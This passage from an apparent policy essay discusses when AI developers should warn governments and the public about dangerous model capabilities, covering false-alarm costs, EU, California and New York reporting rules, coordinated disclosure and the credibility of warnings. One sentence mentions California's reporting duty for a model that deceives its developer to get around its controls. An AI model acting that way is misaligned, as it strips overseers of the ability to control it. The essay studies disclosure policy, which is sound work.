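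The main recipients also differ. Households do not know their county's false-alarm ratio, but a government agency can record every flag, compare it with later evidence, and ask the developer for the test results. An agency may therefore be more sensitive than a household to the actual false-alarm ratio, and better able to use a probability. If it understands base rates, it will not treat three wrong flags out of four as a sign of incompetence. But its leaders may face criticism for acting on a warning that proves wrong, as the forecasters did in the rainfall example from Devon.

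The largest difference is that a warning about AI can advertise the company's product, while a storm warning doesn't advertise anything a weather service sells. More than a third of the people in the telephone interviews already defined a false alarm as a warning without good cause. The public has more reason to see a false alarm that way when it comes from a company that profits from looking powerful. Each false alarm about AI may therefore damage trust more than one about the weather, and nobody can estimate that damage from tornado data.

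### What the law requires

A capability notice concerns what a model could do, as OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra did. An incident notice concerns something that has already happened, such as the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI said did not involve Astra. The main laws set short deadlines for reporting incidents but require much less reporting on capabilities.

| Law | Notice of capability or risk | Notice of an incident |
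|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice | To the European Commission within two weeks, once a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | To the EU's AI Office within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53 | A public report with each new frontier model; a summary of risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | To the same office within 15 days; to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
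| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | Published safety protocols | To the state within 72 hours |

The EU's two-week notice to the Commission is based mainly on computing power, so it shows that a developer has trained a large model, but not whether the model can break into hardened systems. The Code's incident deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved.

California defines a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly requiring actual harm, such as a death or injury after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of the model. But even if no harm results, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This is the closest the incident rules come to requiring developers to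 report a capability.

Astra's test results, as OpenAI has described them, did not count as an incident under any of these laws. If OpenAI had done only what California requires, the state might have learned of the company's doubts about Astra in a routine summary up to three months later.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets the Californian and European rules. It covers the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, a much smaller disaster than those OpenAI's Preparedness Framework addresses. When OpenAI learns of a possible incident, its staff assess how serious it is, then investigate and decide whether the law requires a report. The company says it will meet the legal deadlines, but the framework sets no time limit for reaching that decision.

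The argument for a legal duty to report capabilities is that an incident notice may come too late, especially if the harm is irreversible. The main difficulty is defining what triggers the duty. A duty to report any model that might be dangerous could produce a notice for every new release, while a duty to report only proven capabilities would have let OpenAI stay silent in early August. Legislators could instead require a notice whenever a developer changes its safeguards because of a possible capability. That would make it harder for companies to treat a model as dangerous internally without telling the government. But a company could avoid the notice by leaving its safeguards unchanged, so the rule would need a second trigger, such as a test score.

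### Telling some people first

For now, most capability notices are voluntary. In August, OpenAI notified both the American government and the public. According to the Indian business newspaper Mint, a White House official said the company had briefed the administration on its own initiative and told it of plans to delay Astra's release. The administration was then still working out a formal review of powerful models before release, including how long it would last and what access reviewers would have.

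*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more regular arrangement. It borrows from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and give it time to fix the flaw before they publish. Developers and others who discover a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator, who would judge how urgent the report was and pass it to the people best placed to prepare a defence.

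For a hacking capability, this could give browser makers and hospitals several weeks to strengthen their systems before potential attackers heard about the model. The comparison with software flaws is imperfect, because a maker can usually repair one flaw with one update, but no single update can repair the flaws a model finds across many systems. For biological weapons, defenders might need years to improve vaccines or the screening of DNA orders, so a coordinator would need different deadlines for different dangers.

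Most experts in the 2024 survey by Schuett and colleagues agreed that a company should inform key stakeholders and the public when a model crosses a threshold. They agreed on little else the company should do. The survey's chart of responses seems to run from least to most popular. If so, participants were keener on telling an independent public body about a crossed capability threshold than on telling the government, and least keen on telling the public. That would fit the lower thresholds for institutions in the table at the start of this section. But the survey's statements were about thresholds that a model had exceeded, so they don't show whether participants would want the same notice for a model that only might have crossed one.

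Governments may also need to warn each other. In the November 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive welcomed American steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents (Amodei, 2026). A government has more reason to be careful with a capability notice than with an incident report, because telling a rival that an American company has built a powerful hacking model may encourage the rival to steal it or build its own.

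### The costs of warning early

A public warning also reaches people who want to misuse the model. Thieves learn which company's weights are worth stealing, and attackers learn what they might attempt with similar models. The size of this risk depends on who can already use the model. With an unreleased model, the main added risk is theft, so the developer should secure the weights before warning the public. If the model is already on sale, attackers can try it the same day, so the developer should first restrict the dangerous uses. A developer can also leave details out of the warning. OpenAI announced its first conclusion about Astra without test scores, which gave attackers little useful information but made the conclusion hard for outsiders to check.

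After a company issues a warning, customers may postpone a purchase or move to a competitor that has issued none. Competitors may work faster once they learn that the capability is within reach. If the company's shares trade publicly, people who learn of the warning early could profit by buying or selling shares before it becomes public, which is a reason to keep any period of private notice short and to record who received it.

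A warning may also be good publicity. Mint reported that on 1 August, six days before the warning about Astra, OpenAI published 249 pages of results in which the model solved ten mathematical problems that had been open for at least a decade. Someone who saw both announcements could reasonably wonder whether the warning was partly meant to reinforce the earlier one. The timing doesn't show that it was, and OpenAI's later tests supported the warning.

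Such suspicion makes even honest warnings less informative. In the earlier hypothetical example of 1,000 models, a flag raised the probability of danger from 5 to 32 percent. Suppose that some developers also want publicity and warn about half of their harmless models. If recipients think that half of all developers do this and can't tell which ones, a warning raises the probability only to 14 percent. A government that would act at 20 percent would then ignore a warning even from an honest developer.

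Recipients can give more weight to warnings that cost the developer money. A company that delays a product or stops training loses money even if the model turns out to be harmless, so this is an expensive way to get attention. OpenAI paused some work and planned a delayed release alongside its August warning, which makes the warning more credible than an announcement alone. However, a company may delay a product for other reasons and present the delay as caution.

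A reputation for caution also has commercial value. Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says these practices sometimes have a similar effect on customers and the media. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or much of its commercial lead, for the sake of its mission. Both claims may well be true, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a particular warning hurt the company's business more than it helped. Participants in the survey by Schuett and colleagues saw conflicts of interest as a challenge in setting and evaluating thresholds, and thought that companies may underestimate risks to stay below a threshold.

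Independent testing can reduce the suspicion, but a public warning may have to go out before outsiders finish their tests. In that case, a developer could give a public body a dated notice stating its probability estimate, the evidence behind it and the actions it has taken. The developer would agree that the body will publish the notice after a fixed period. Hospitals and other defenders would get time to prepare, and the company could not later change its claims. Because a company seeking publicity would prefer people to forget its false alarms, the public body could also keep the notices that turned out to be wrong.
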